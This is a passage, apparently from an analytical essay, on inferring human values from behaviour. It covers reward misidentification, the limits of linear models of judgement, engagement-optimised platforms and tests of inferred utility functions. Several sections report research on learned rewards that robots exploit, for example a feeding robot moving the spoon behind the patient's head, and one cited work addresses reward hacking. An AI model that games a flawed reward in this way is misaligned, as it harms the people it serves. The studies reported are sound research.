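The 95% measured how often nearness and quiet coincided in the town as it was. Someone who chooses a site only for nearness has no reason to make sure it is also quiet, and the nearest available site may well be noisy. The investor could have seen this problem only in the five trips on which nearness and quiet did not coincide, which were a small part of the record.

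The true account, "Prefers the quietest", would score 100% and win if the analyst had accurate noise readings, but noise is harder to measure than distance. If the readings identify the wrong café on six trips, the true account scores 94% and loses. If nobody recorded noise, the analyst can't consider it.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar mistake in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An AI agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, and the score won't show the difference until someone moves the coin.

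### Formulas that imitate a judge

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone fitted a reward function to drivers. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wanted to describe how clinicians turn symptoms and test scores into a judgement about a patient. He wrote the judgement J as a weighted sum of the items of information x:

J = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

and chose the weights that best matched a clinician's actual judgements. By his standard, a formula adequately describes the clinician's mental process when it predicts the judgements well. "Paramorphic" was his word for the limits of such a description. The clinician doesn't compute a weighted average, even though a weighted average can simulate her.

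Individual weights can be misleading too. In one of Hoffman's examples, the first item correlates 0.4 with the judgement, the second doesn't correlate with it, and the two items correlate about 0.71 with each other. The best-fitting weights are 0.80 and −0.57. The second weight would be the same if the clinician had never seen the second item, so it isn't evidence of a strong aversion. That item improves the prediction only by cancelling irrelevant variation in the first. Hoffman corrected for this by multiplying each weight by the item's own correlation with the judgement, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In this example, the corrected weights are 1 and 0, which correctly gives the second item no importance.

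The remedy works only if the formula includes the information that the judge used. Hoffman considers a judge who estimates people's intelligence from their school marks and ignores their fathers' IQs, also in the file. If the father's IQ is related to the judgements only through the marks, it gets a weight of zero when the formula includes the marks, but a positive weight when the analyst leaves them out. For example, if the judgements correlate 0.9 with the marks, and the marks correlate 0.7 with the father's IQ, then the father's IQ correlates 0.63 with the judgements, even though the judge never looked at it.

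Even with the right items, accurate predictions are weak evidence about the weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors would rate 111 graduate students in psychology from their exam scores, undergraduate marks and the selectivity of their colleges. Predictions with fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the ratings of students who hadn't been used to fit them. Weighting the three items equally gave 0.48. The admissions committee's assessments correlated 0.19 with the ratings, though comparable assessments existed for only 23 students. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) argues that even formulas with random weights outperform real judges, provided that each item counts in the right direction.

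Researchers call this the flat maximum, because the plot of accuracy against the weights has a broad, almost level top. For example, Ines is looking for an apartment, and light matters three times as much to her as quiet. Among the apartments on the market, light and quiet have a correlation of 0.5, and both follow a bell curve. Three formulas compare with her own ranking as follows.

| Weight on light : weight on quiet | Correlation with Ines's scores | Pairs of flats ranked as she ranks them |
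|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 (her own) | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 1 : 3 | 0.85 | 82% |

The last formula reverses Ines's priorities but still predicts 82% of pairs correctly. If light and quiet had a correlation of 0.8, it would predict about 89% correctly. If Ines made a few mistakes, an analyst could need a lot of data to tell the formulas apart.

An architect might then design a flat that is two standard deviations above average for light and two below for quiet. It scores 4 under Ines's own weights and −4 under the reversed weights.

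*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that the effect is useful because someone building a practical system can choose whichever formula is cheapest to develop and easiest to use. This is sensible advice for an estate agent forecasting which existing flats will let, but the architect needs to know the weights themselves.

A formula can outperform the person it imitates. Dawes reports that when 29 clinical psychologists tried to distinguish neurosis from psychosis using personality tests, formulas fitted to their judgements did better than 26 of them. *Man vs Model of Man* found that such formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians even on new cases. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps a person's general policy and removes her inconsistency. The researchers could tell that the formulas were better because they had a diagnosis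 to check them against. There is no comparable record of what a person values, so the same kind of check could not show whether an assistant acts on her values more consistently than she does.

### Learned rewards that pass their tests

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how badly a program can perform when it optimises a function that predicts well. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They defined a true reward for each task and used it to label which movement was better in 52,326 pairs of robot movements. A neural network learned a reward function from the labels. The researchers tested this function on new pairs, then trained one robot to maximise it and another to maximise the true reward.

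| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success rate when maximising the learned reward | Success rate when maximising the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward function scored the robots' unsuccessful behaviour higher than the successful behaviour, so a lack of training doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, most of the example movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which keeps falling below zero after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. As with Leo's cafés, two features that had coincided in the data stopped coinciding when something maximised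 one of them.

Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant features from the network's input greatly improved performance in the reaching task. They also found that some learned rewards with a test accuracy above 99% still led to bad policies, and that the policy sometimes got worse as accuracy on held-out data rose.

A small average error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose an assistant learns how much a woman likes each of 1,000 dishes, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these has a score of 0.9. She hates the remaining dish, so its true score is 0, but the assistant gives it 1. If every dish appears equally often in the data, the average error is only 0.001. But an assistant that maximises the learned score will serve her that dish every night, with a regret of 0.9 per meal.

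That example is deliberately extreme. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how closely error and regret are related in practice, using reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Nobody can observe the true human reward function, so they trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped and treated each in turn as the true one. They then compared the accuracy of each of the other nine with how well a language model optimised for it scored on the reward model treated as true.

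A reward model's accuracy partly predicted the result. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 when the language model produced several answers and the program picked the one with the highest score. It was 0.61 with PPO, an algorithm that changes the language model itself and optimises more aggressively, and only about 0.15 with PPO on mathematics questions. Reward models of similar accuracy could also lead to quite different amounts of regret. Accuracy about the best answers mattered more under PPO, because training moves the language model towards those answers.

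*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, training a language model with the more accurate reward model can improve the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate one. This happens when the more accurate reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model currently produces, which leaves the language model little to learn from.

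How researchers test a learned reward can hide such problems. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that most earlier work judged a reward function by the policy trained alongside it. They showed that such a reward function can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes correcting a flawed reward function with feedback on the policies it produces, and proves bounds on total regret under certain assumptions. In Leo's case, this would mean opening a temporary café near his home and asking him about it before building a permanent one.

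### What an observer can predict about new situations

Accuracy in familiar circumstances sometimes allows firm conclusions about unfamiliar ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out which conclusions follow for an idealised AI agent. The agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and this model is right about what each decision does in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. The observer sees the decisions and the resulting utility but not the model. She can rule out a decision in a new environment only if, under every model that fits her observations, some other decision has higher expected utility.

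One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients, 40% have healthy blood pressure. A cures half of these patients, and B cures all of them. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Will the AI choose B?

It seems likely, but the observations don't establish it, because nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure is healthy. In the worst case for B, it would cure none of them and A would cure them all. B would cure 40% of patients overall and A would cure 80%, giving B an advantage of −0.4. In the best case for B, it would cure everyone and A would cure only 20%, giving B an advantage of 0.8. B's advantage in the AI's model could be anywhere between these limits, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

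The observer could rule out A if the new situation had been more common in the old data. If 80% of the patients in that data had healthy blood pressure, B would cure at least 80% after the change and A at most 60%, so the AI would certainly not choose A. With these cure rates, the observer can rule out A whenever more than two-thirds of the patients in the old data have healthy blood pressure.

Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the limits. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients will change, not how, she can't rule out any decision, however much she has observed.

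These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is maximising. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted its own idea of health instead of the measure the observer sees. If the agent's idea agrees in at least 90% of the cases where the measure indicates health, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows of no connection between the two, the limit is −1, and the observer can infer nothing from the observations about which treatment the agent will choose.

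Someone observing a person usually knows less than this. People don't reliably maximise anything, and the record of their choices doesn't include their utility. Bellot and colleagues show that agents are harder to predict when they only roughly maximise their utility, so the limits for people are probably wider.

### When the true account predicts better

A defender of prediction could reply that these false accounts predict best only because the analyst isn't looking closely enough. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable. The way a person studies may show that she is working towards something, so an account that includes her goal should predict the details better.

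For example, suppose Rosa studies one of five districts each day. Someone who memorised streets for fun might choose each district with a probability of 20%. Under the exam account, she has a 60% chance of choosing the district she knows worst and a 10% chance of choosing each of the others. If she does behave like this, the exam account gains about 0.38 a day on the logarithmic score, or about 38 over the 99 days, compared with its earlier loss of only 0.6.

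But the analyst gets this benefit only if he recorded the districts and has the right theory of how Rosa revises. If his exam account assumes that she follows the order of the textbook, it might give a 60% probability to a district that she chooses on only 10% of days. The account would then lose by about 51, even though it is right about why she studies, and would have scored better without predicting the districts.

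Steinhardt and Evans give a historical example of this danger. Linguists describe sentences as branching trees, but the most successful language models of the time treated text more or less as a chain of words, and they predicted the next word better than models with trees built in. Large neural networks have since replaced those simple models, but they don't usually have grammatical trees built in either.

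Expert judgement seems highly nonlinear, in that the meaning of one test score can depend on the others, but *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment: Communal Nonlinearity and Nonlinear Accuracy* notes that earlier studies of clinicians had found little or no sign of this. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment: Meehl's data revisited* attributes this to a lack of good nonlinear models. It reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' judgements and found that a model that accounts for how widely a patient's scores are scattered fitted better than a weighted sum. The weighted sum may therefore have looked so good partly because the nonlinear models it was compared with were poor.

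Better prediction and better values also went together in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). The paper assumes that people prefer the clip with less regret, rather than the one with more reward. This assumption described people's actual preferences better, and policies trained on the resulting rewards were better aligned. The paper also proves that, with unlimited data from people who choose this way, the method finds a reward function with the right optimal policies.

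The reply therefore holds when the rival accounts predict different things about details the analyst has recorded, and the true account is specific and accurate enough to predict those details correctly. It doesn't help when a false account, such as the one in which the tea drinker loves coffee but always thwarts herself, predicts the same details as the true one. Even a minute-by-minute record of Bob's smoking wouldn't show whether he values it.

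## Choices people make but do not endorse

Some behaviour is easy to predict because it comes from habit, temptation or social pressure, as in the smoker's case. Online platforms face the problem on a far larger scale, since they infer what people want mainly from what they click on and how long they watch. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

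A platform that ranks content by engagement treats engagement as revealed preference. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that this favours impulsive behaviour, because fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike across people, which makes them easier to predict. If that's right, a platform can keep improving its predictions while learning less and less about what its users would choose on reflection. The paper reports no new data, but economists and computer scientists have modelled the mechanism in detail and tested parts of it on real users.

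### Potato chips and salad

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, but she was hoping somebody would take it away. If she had emptied the salad bowl instead, she might have welcomed a refill. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turn this example into a model of a user scrolling through a feed. The platform's only goal in the model is to make the user happy, but it can observe only how long she stays.

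Call her Nora. Two systems share control of her behaviour, an impulsive one and a reflective one, and four numbers describe her visit:

- W is what each item costs her, because she could be doing something else.
- v̄ is the average value of an item while she is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system, in which case she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

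Her visit has two phases. In the first she wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v̄ − W from each. In the second she has had enough, but she keeps scrolling until an item fails to hook her. This takes p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

Utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective system foresees all this, and if the expected utility is negative, Nora doesn't open the app.

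Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.9, and the platform can adjust how moreish its feed is by changing p.

| p | Average session (items) | Nora's utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform would see each step up to p = 0.9 as an improvement, but each one makes Nora worse off. Her sessions are longest, at 20 items, when p is about 0.91, and there her utility is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement always leaves the user with zero utility when p is the only thing the platform can change. If the platform makes the feed any more moreish than this, its most engaged user suddenly quits.

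The platform can't tell in advance from session length that a feed will be worth less to Nora. A feed with no hooks that held her interest for 14 items instead of 10 would be worth 14 to her. The feed with p = 0.8 also keeps her for 14 items, but it's worth 6.

### Why recommending only good things fails

The obvious remedy is to recommend whatever is best for Nora. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, show why this can fail too. In their model each option has an enrichment, u, which is what the person really wants to maximise, and a temptation, v, which is its pull in the moment. She chooses the option with the highest score:

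Choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. Suppose Nora's λ is 0.4 and she is deciding how to spend an evening.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Prank videos | 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Scrolling on her phone instead | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

A video service that ranks by engagement suggests prank videos to Nora. She watches them, which is worth 2 to her. If the service suggests only a documentary, she picks up her phone instead, which is worth 1. The best suggestion is a drama, which is worth 6 to her and tempting enough that she watches it rather than picking up her phone. If the service suggested the prank videos alongside the drama, she would watch the prank videos and get only 2.

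One of the paper's authors once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

The right suggestion also depends on what Nora would otherwise be doing. She might have an exam in the morning and be about to revise. Revision has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, which gives it a choice score of 4.2. All three suggestions score higher, so she would choose any of them over revision, and the service would help her most by suggesting nothing.

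Engagement can be a poor guide to what people value even without temptation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who always choose whatever is best for them. Most mildly dislike niche content, while a few love it. A click counts the same whether somebody loves an item or just prefers it to nothing, so a platform that maximises clicks shows only popular content and never discovers who the enthusiasts are. In one set of results, a policy that tried out some niche content raised average utility by 53% and lowered engagement by only 0.12%. The average is a little misleading because the model assumes that enthusiasts are very rare and enjoy niche content enormously, so a tiny minority receives almost all of the gain.

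### Users who try to train the algorithm

People who know that an algorithm is learning from them sometimes change their behaviour to teach it something. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what they give up by doing so. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides whether to start listening, but her impulses determine when she stops. The music service aims to keep her listening for as long as possible.

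Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 40 minutes on average and calm music for 10. If she accepts every suggestion, the service has no reason to offer calm music. To change that, she has to accept the singer less than a quarter of the time (10/40). Each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have enjoyed somewhat, in exchange for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that steering the algorithm is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up adapting to the algorithm's objective instead. How far ahead users must look can be a long way, and it depends partly on other users, whose behaviour shapes what the service offers by default.

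If the service adds a button that does nothing except record that the user made the effort to press it, she can signal her lack of interest without refusing so many songs, and the necessary horizon becomes much shorter. This is a theoretical result that assumes the algorithm responds optimally to its users. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) write that in practice only a small minority of users touch the controls that platforms already offer. They propose recommenders built on language models, which would let people state their goals in ordinary words and correct the system's record of them. The woman could then ask for calm music during working hours. Lazar and colleagues list robust modelling of preferences among the problems still unsolved.

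Steering also makes behaviour harder to interpret. A program that takes the woman's refusals at face value will infer that she dislikes the singer. It will be wrong that same evening, when she has finished work and wants to hear the singer.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter's ranking matched what people said they wanted. They recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

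Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it picked lower, by 0.18. They also judged that these tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations more). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

Ranking by engagement did a little better than no ranking for tweets in general, but it failed on one kind of content, where people apparently react strongly to things they would rather not see. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets in a survey isn't much like scrolling.

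### Paying people to use their phones less

The Twitter study compares what people do with what they say, while *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) examines what people do when they can restrict themselves. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They assigned two treatments at random.

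The first was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour by which people cut their use over three weeks. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore seems to weaken the habit.

The second treatment let people set daily limits on their own apps, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone whose choices always matched her plans would have no reason to pay for the limits.

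Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more today than one would have chosen in advance. If the limits remove all such problems, then the problems immediately add 22 minutes of use a day. Extra use today also strengthens the habit, which raises use on later days. With this effect included, their model implies that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day (31%) less if they had no self-control problems.

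The 22 minutes was measured, but the 48 is an extrapolation that relies on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. Most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave larger numbers. The study took place early in the pandemic, its participants had volunteered, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. The researchers expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The usual summary, "31% of social media use", is slightly imprecise because the six apps include web browsers.

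### Apps that people wish did not exist

Even a person with perfect self-control can be unhappy with the products she uses. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which American college students put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to leave on her own, and then how much she would need if all the other participating students at her university had also received an offer to leave. Finally, they asked how much she would demand or pay to have all of them leave, herself included.

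| Average answer among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others have offers too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who are worse off because the platform exists | 60% | 46% |

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user in the study is $24 worse off when she and everyone else are on it, and $79 worse off if she is the only one to leave. She is therefore $55 better off staying than leaving, and her behaviour can reveal only this difference. An economist who reads the $55 as the benefit of TikTok would wrongly conclude that its existence makes her better off.

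Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps to check that the students weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology companies. The average student wanted everyone to keep the navigation apps.

The table covers only people who agreed to take part, who were 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The true share of users with this preference is therefore probably lower than the table suggests, though still large. The students also had to imagine a campus-wide shutdown that would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the university. On average, participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching that target at about 45%.

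Temptation and social pressure call for different kinds of help, even when they lead to identical viewing records on an app such as TikTok. Someone who scrolls for longer than she planned may thank an assistant for locking the app at ten o'clock. A student who uses the app only because her friends do would probably defend her choice after any amount of reflection, as long as her friends keep using it. She objects to the situation their use puts her in, and an assistant that locked out only her would make her worse off.

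### Who is to say that it's a mistake?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a modelling choice, and a critic can reasonably ask why the part of Nora that plans should overrule the part that is having fun. A platform or government that acts on such a model might deprive people of things they enjoy because of a theory about their minds.

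Their model can represent part of this worry, since the content that hooks people may also be better content. If the average value of an item in the first table's feed rises with its pull, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1, Nora's utility is highest when p is about 0.68, where a visit is worth 14.7 to her. A feed with no pull would be worth 10, so a well-meaning designer who removed every hook would deprive her of about a third of the value she could have had. Past 0.68 her sessions keep getting longer but her utility falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.95, where she averages nearly 30 items.

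In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the phone experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits. On these figures, people overuse something that is good for them overall. But at least some of the benefit estimates come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays, the same question that produced the misleading $55.

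The bonus for cutting back raised an overall index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people reported better concentration and less distraction. Its effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant, though people cut back for only a few weeks.

The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that people in the experiment set their own limits on apps such as Instagram. Optional limits also let each person decide, which matters because people differ widely. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. According to the model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A uniform cap would annoy people with small self-control problems and might barely help those with large ones.

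That reply doesn't cover the student on TikTok, who can't solve her problem by restricting herself. A ban would help the 60% of users in the study who were worse off because of the platform, at the expense of the rest. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) discuss taxes and restrictions, but think their findings most strongly support regulating features that attract users by making life worse for people who stay away. Their earlier paper gives the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone. A rule against such features would leave everyone free to use the product.

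### Are stated preferences any better?

People asked what they want may give the answer they think the researcher hopes for, or get bored halfway through twenty tweets. Even a costly commitment can mislead. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Carrera and others, which found that people sometimes sign up for commitment schemes by mistake or to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues think this is less likely to explain their own result, because their participants kept renewing limits for 12 weeks, and those who used the limits most also scored higher on other measures of poor self-control. A different method, based on how highly people valued the bonus, gave an even larger estimate of the self-control problem.

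People can also misjudge their own behaviour. Participants in the control group kept underestimating how much they would use the apps in the next period, by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of their recent use. Stated preferences are also not always wiser than the choices people make. The author who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* was stating a preference, but for four months Netflix could learn very little from it about how that person wanted to spend an evening.

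Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's twenty or so tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A dislike of hearing from political opponents may therefore be a considered preference and not just an impulse. Twitter had picked about half of the available tweets for engagement, so there may also have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

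Endorsement is a standard for what a person values, so a result that meets it may still be bad for other people. The researchers got a better result by changing how they broke ties. When a participant was equally happy to see two tweets, the researchers chose the one without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The method applies a value the researchers hold where users had expressed no preference.

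### Combining ratings with choices

Clicks and ratings together may reveal more than either does alone if they are unreliable in different ways. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings, like choices, reflect a mixture of enrichment and temptation, but that people give enrichment more weight when rating something than when choosing it, because rating takes more thought.

Nora's prank videos show how this helps. Their choice score was 6.8, with a weight of 0.4 on enrichment. Suppose that when she rates things the weight is 0.8, so that she gives the videos 3.6. The service now has two equations:

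0.4u + 0.6v = 6.8

0.8u + 0.2v = 3.6

The solution is u = 2 and v = 10, the true values. Taken at face value, her rating would have put the enrichment too high, at 3.6, and her choices would have put it far higher.

Real data are harder to learn from, because a service observes which option somebody picked instead of a score, and it must also learn about alternatives outside the platform. In simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings, the method of Anwar and colleagues consistently did better than both systems that trusted choices and systems that recommended purely for enrichment. But enrichment cannot be observed, so nobody can check the estimates for real users against the truth.

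The result also depends on which source the analyst trusts more. Suppose he believes that people reveal their real tastes when they choose and say what sounds respectable when they rate. He swaps the two weights:

0.8u + 0.2v = 6.8

0.4u + 0.6v = 3.6

Now u = 8.4 and v = 0.4, and the prank videos are the most enriching thing Nora watches. Both analysts have the same choices and ratings. The screen-time experiment supports the first analyst, at least for people willing to pay for limits on their own use. For the 42% who didn't want to change anything, it gives no reason to think their choices were the less reliable guide.

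## How to test whether an inference has captured values

The two analysts who disagreed about Nora's prank videos both fitted her choices and ratings exactly, so the fit can't show which of them is right. Seven tests can provide other evidence about an inferred utility function, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

Maya, an accountant, stays at the office until nine on four evenings out of five. A program that uses the Boltzmann rule infers that she prefers evenings at work to evenings at home by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 σ. This inference could be wrong in many ways, and each test detects different errors.

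| Test | Mistake about Maya it can expose | Mistake that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices held back from the fit | One frantic month produced most of the late evenings | She stays because the trains before nine are unreliable |
| Predict after the surroundings or options change | She stays because of the trains | She stays because she wrongly thinks her boss counts the hours |
| Predict after correcting a false belief | She stays because of what she believes about her boss | She stays out of habit |
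| Repeat with other question formats and at other times | She prefers work in one wording and home in another | She exaggerates her devotion whenever anyone asks |
| Repeat with rival behavioural models | She puts her work off all afternoon | She stays because a colleague pressures her, which every model leaves out |
| Ask whether she endorses the result | She wishes she went home | The questioner has talked her into it |
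| Show her the outcome the function ranks highest | The function favours a life with no evenings at home | The top outcome suits her, but the ranking below it is wrong |

The order of the tests is only rough, because passing a later test doesn't guarantee passing an earlier one. For example, the commuter who sincerely thinks cycling would be best endorses a ranking that predicts almost nothing she does.

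### Predicting choices held back from the fit

The first test is to set aside part of the record of behaviour, fit the utility function to the rest and use it to predict the part set aside. Brian Ziebart and colleagues did this in 2008 with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-back routes, according to Rawat and Rust.

If the analyst divides the record by setting aside random evenings from Maya's year, a month of audit deadlines affects both parts equally and he won't notice its influence. Setting aside whole months would expose it.

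The test also becomes weaker each time the modeller revises the model after seeing the data used to test it. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, note that economists often revise a model until it matches particular statistics in their data, so they regard a good fit to the same data as useful evidence but not usually compelling.

Predicting the future is harder, though less so if the future continues a trend. Michael Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of job choice to American men aged 16 to 26, then forecast their jobs between 27 and 44. Its forecasts were better than a simpler statistical model's for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs. A version in which the men ignored the future gave implausible forecasts, so the test did rule that version out. But careers change with age in fairly regular ways, and the models include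 those trends. Todd and Wolpin doubt that such forecasts can distinguish between similar models.

### Changing the surroundings

In the second test, the analyst changes the person's options or their consequences, and predicts what the person will do before observing it. The eyesight test that let Rosa skip her exam was one such change.

Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that passes any test on familiar behaviour and can fail this one. With σ set to 1, it is

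r̂(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

so the reward for an action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This function reproduces her behaviour perfectly, but it counts everything that follows from an action as part of the action's immediate reward.

Suppose Tess dislikes carrying an umbrella (−1) and dislikes getting wet a good deal more (−4). It rains on half of all days. Leaving the umbrella at home costs her 2 on average and carrying it costs 1, so she carries it on 73% of days. The logarithmic copy gives carrying a reward of −0.31 and leaving it −1.31, and it gives getting wet a reward of 0. Here is how often each function predicts that she will carry the umbrella:

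| Circumstances | Her true reward function | The logarithmic copy |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 73% | 73% |
| A charity pays her a bonus worth 1 to carry its umbrella | 88% | 88% |
| She moves somewhere it never rains | 27% | 73% |

The copy passes the test in the second row because the bonus adds the same known amount to both functions. It fails the test in the third because it contains no information about why she wanted the umbrella. Rawat and Rust cite several papers showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold even when the behaviour doesn't determine the reward function. A change in circumstances is therefore a useful test only if the rival accounts predict different outcomes.

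Machines show the same difference. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk and then disabled two of its legs. One training method had mixed up the reward with how the original body moved, and the ant trained with it failed completely. Another method had separated the reward from that movement, and an ant trained on its reward learned to crawl.

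### The school subsidy experiment in Mexico

Economists have run one of the most convincing tests of this kind on families in Mexico. In 1997 the country began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural parents if their children attended school on at least 85% of days. The payments averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of the average family's income, and more than three-quarters of the money paid depended on schooling. To evaluate the programme, its organisers randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to go without. The surveys covered 14,856 households in the first group and 9,221 in the second.

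Todd and Wolpin modelled couples who decide over time whether to have another child and whether each child up to the age of 15 goes to school or works. The parents in the model care about their children's schooling and about household consumption, which a working child's wages increase. They fitted the model to data from the control villages, and from the other villages before the payments started, so nobody in the data had ever received a subsidy.

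The model could predict the effect of a subsidy because children's wages varied. A child at school gives up a wage, so attendance at different wages shows how strongly parents respond to money. If a child could earn 100 pesos, a subsidy of 40 cuts the cost of schooling to 60, and the family should act roughly like one whose child could earn only 60.

Todd and Wolpin report that the predictions tracked the experimental results closely. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), kept the same method of validation. Random assignment makes this a stronger test than the forecasts of men's careers, because the two groups of villages came from the same population, so a model that was right about one should have been right about the other. The experiment also measured the true effect without relying on the model.

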